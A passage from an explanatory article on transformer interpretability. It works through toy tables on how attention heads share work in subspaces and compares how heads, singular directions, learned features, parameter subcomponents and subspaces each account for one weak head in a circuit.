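| Attention of head A | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Attention of head B | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| First subspace: 1.5 × A − 0.5 × B | 1 | 0 |
| Second subspace: 1.5 × B − 0.5 × A | 0 | 1 |

Both heads attend to more than one position, but each subspace still receives exactly the right information. Without head B, the first subspace would receive 1.125 from position 1 and 0.375 from position 2. B mostly subtracts an unwanted signal from the first subspace, but it is the main contributor to the second.

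The last two rows of the table show the quantity that matters. The paper calls its version effective subspace attention, a number that combines where the heads attend with what they write into a given subspace. Training constrains only this total, so heads may specialise in one process, work together on one, or contribute to several, depending on the sequences, the number of heads and the course of training. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes another case, a one-layer, two-head model that solves its task perfectly through interference between the heads.

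The calculation is exact here because the researchers designed the task and know which subspaces to look at. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the subspaces.

### One weak head, described in each unit

Suppose the ten heads in the earlier invented example are in two layers and write along the inhibition direction. The head that writes 3.0 is in layer 8 with four of the outside heads (which write 0.3 each), and the head that writes 2.5 is in layer 7 with the other four outside heads. Suppose also that training has found the right direction for the learned units. The table shows what happens to one of the outside heads in layer 8.

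| Unit | Description of the outside head | What still needs a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Removing it lowers the attention to Mary by 0.003 | The effect of each head |
| Singular directions | Its 0.3 is divided among its own directions | The effect of each direction, set by $\lambda$ |
| Learned features | It supplies 7% of what layer 8 writes along one feature | Which features count |
| Parameter subcomponents | It is part of one piece of layer 8's output matrix | Which pieces are necessary |
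| Subspace first | It supplies 3.8% of the total in the channel | Which directions belong to the channel |
| Effective subspace attention | It is one term in a total | Which subspace to measure |

If a circuit is made of heads or singular directions, we still have to decide whether the outside head, or each of its directions, belongs to the circuit. The cutoff can include one contribution and exclude an identical one.

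Learned features and parameter subcomponents can combine the strong head and its four weak neighbours in layer 7 into one unit, so there is no need to decide separately whether the weak heads belong in the circuit. That decision would still be necessary if the weak heads were in a different layer from the strong one. If they were in layer 6, for example, the unit there would carry a signal of 1.2 with no strong head beside it, and a cutoff could remove all four at once.

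When a circuit is made of subspaces, the researcher doesn't have to classify each head as in or out, because each has a share of the total, positive or negative. The researcher instead chooses how many directions to include, and that choice can leave out more of the signal than omitting weak heads would. For example, a circuit defined as the S-inhibition heads' best-matching directions could count every head that writes along them and still leave out more than half of the effect that Merullo and colleagues measured.
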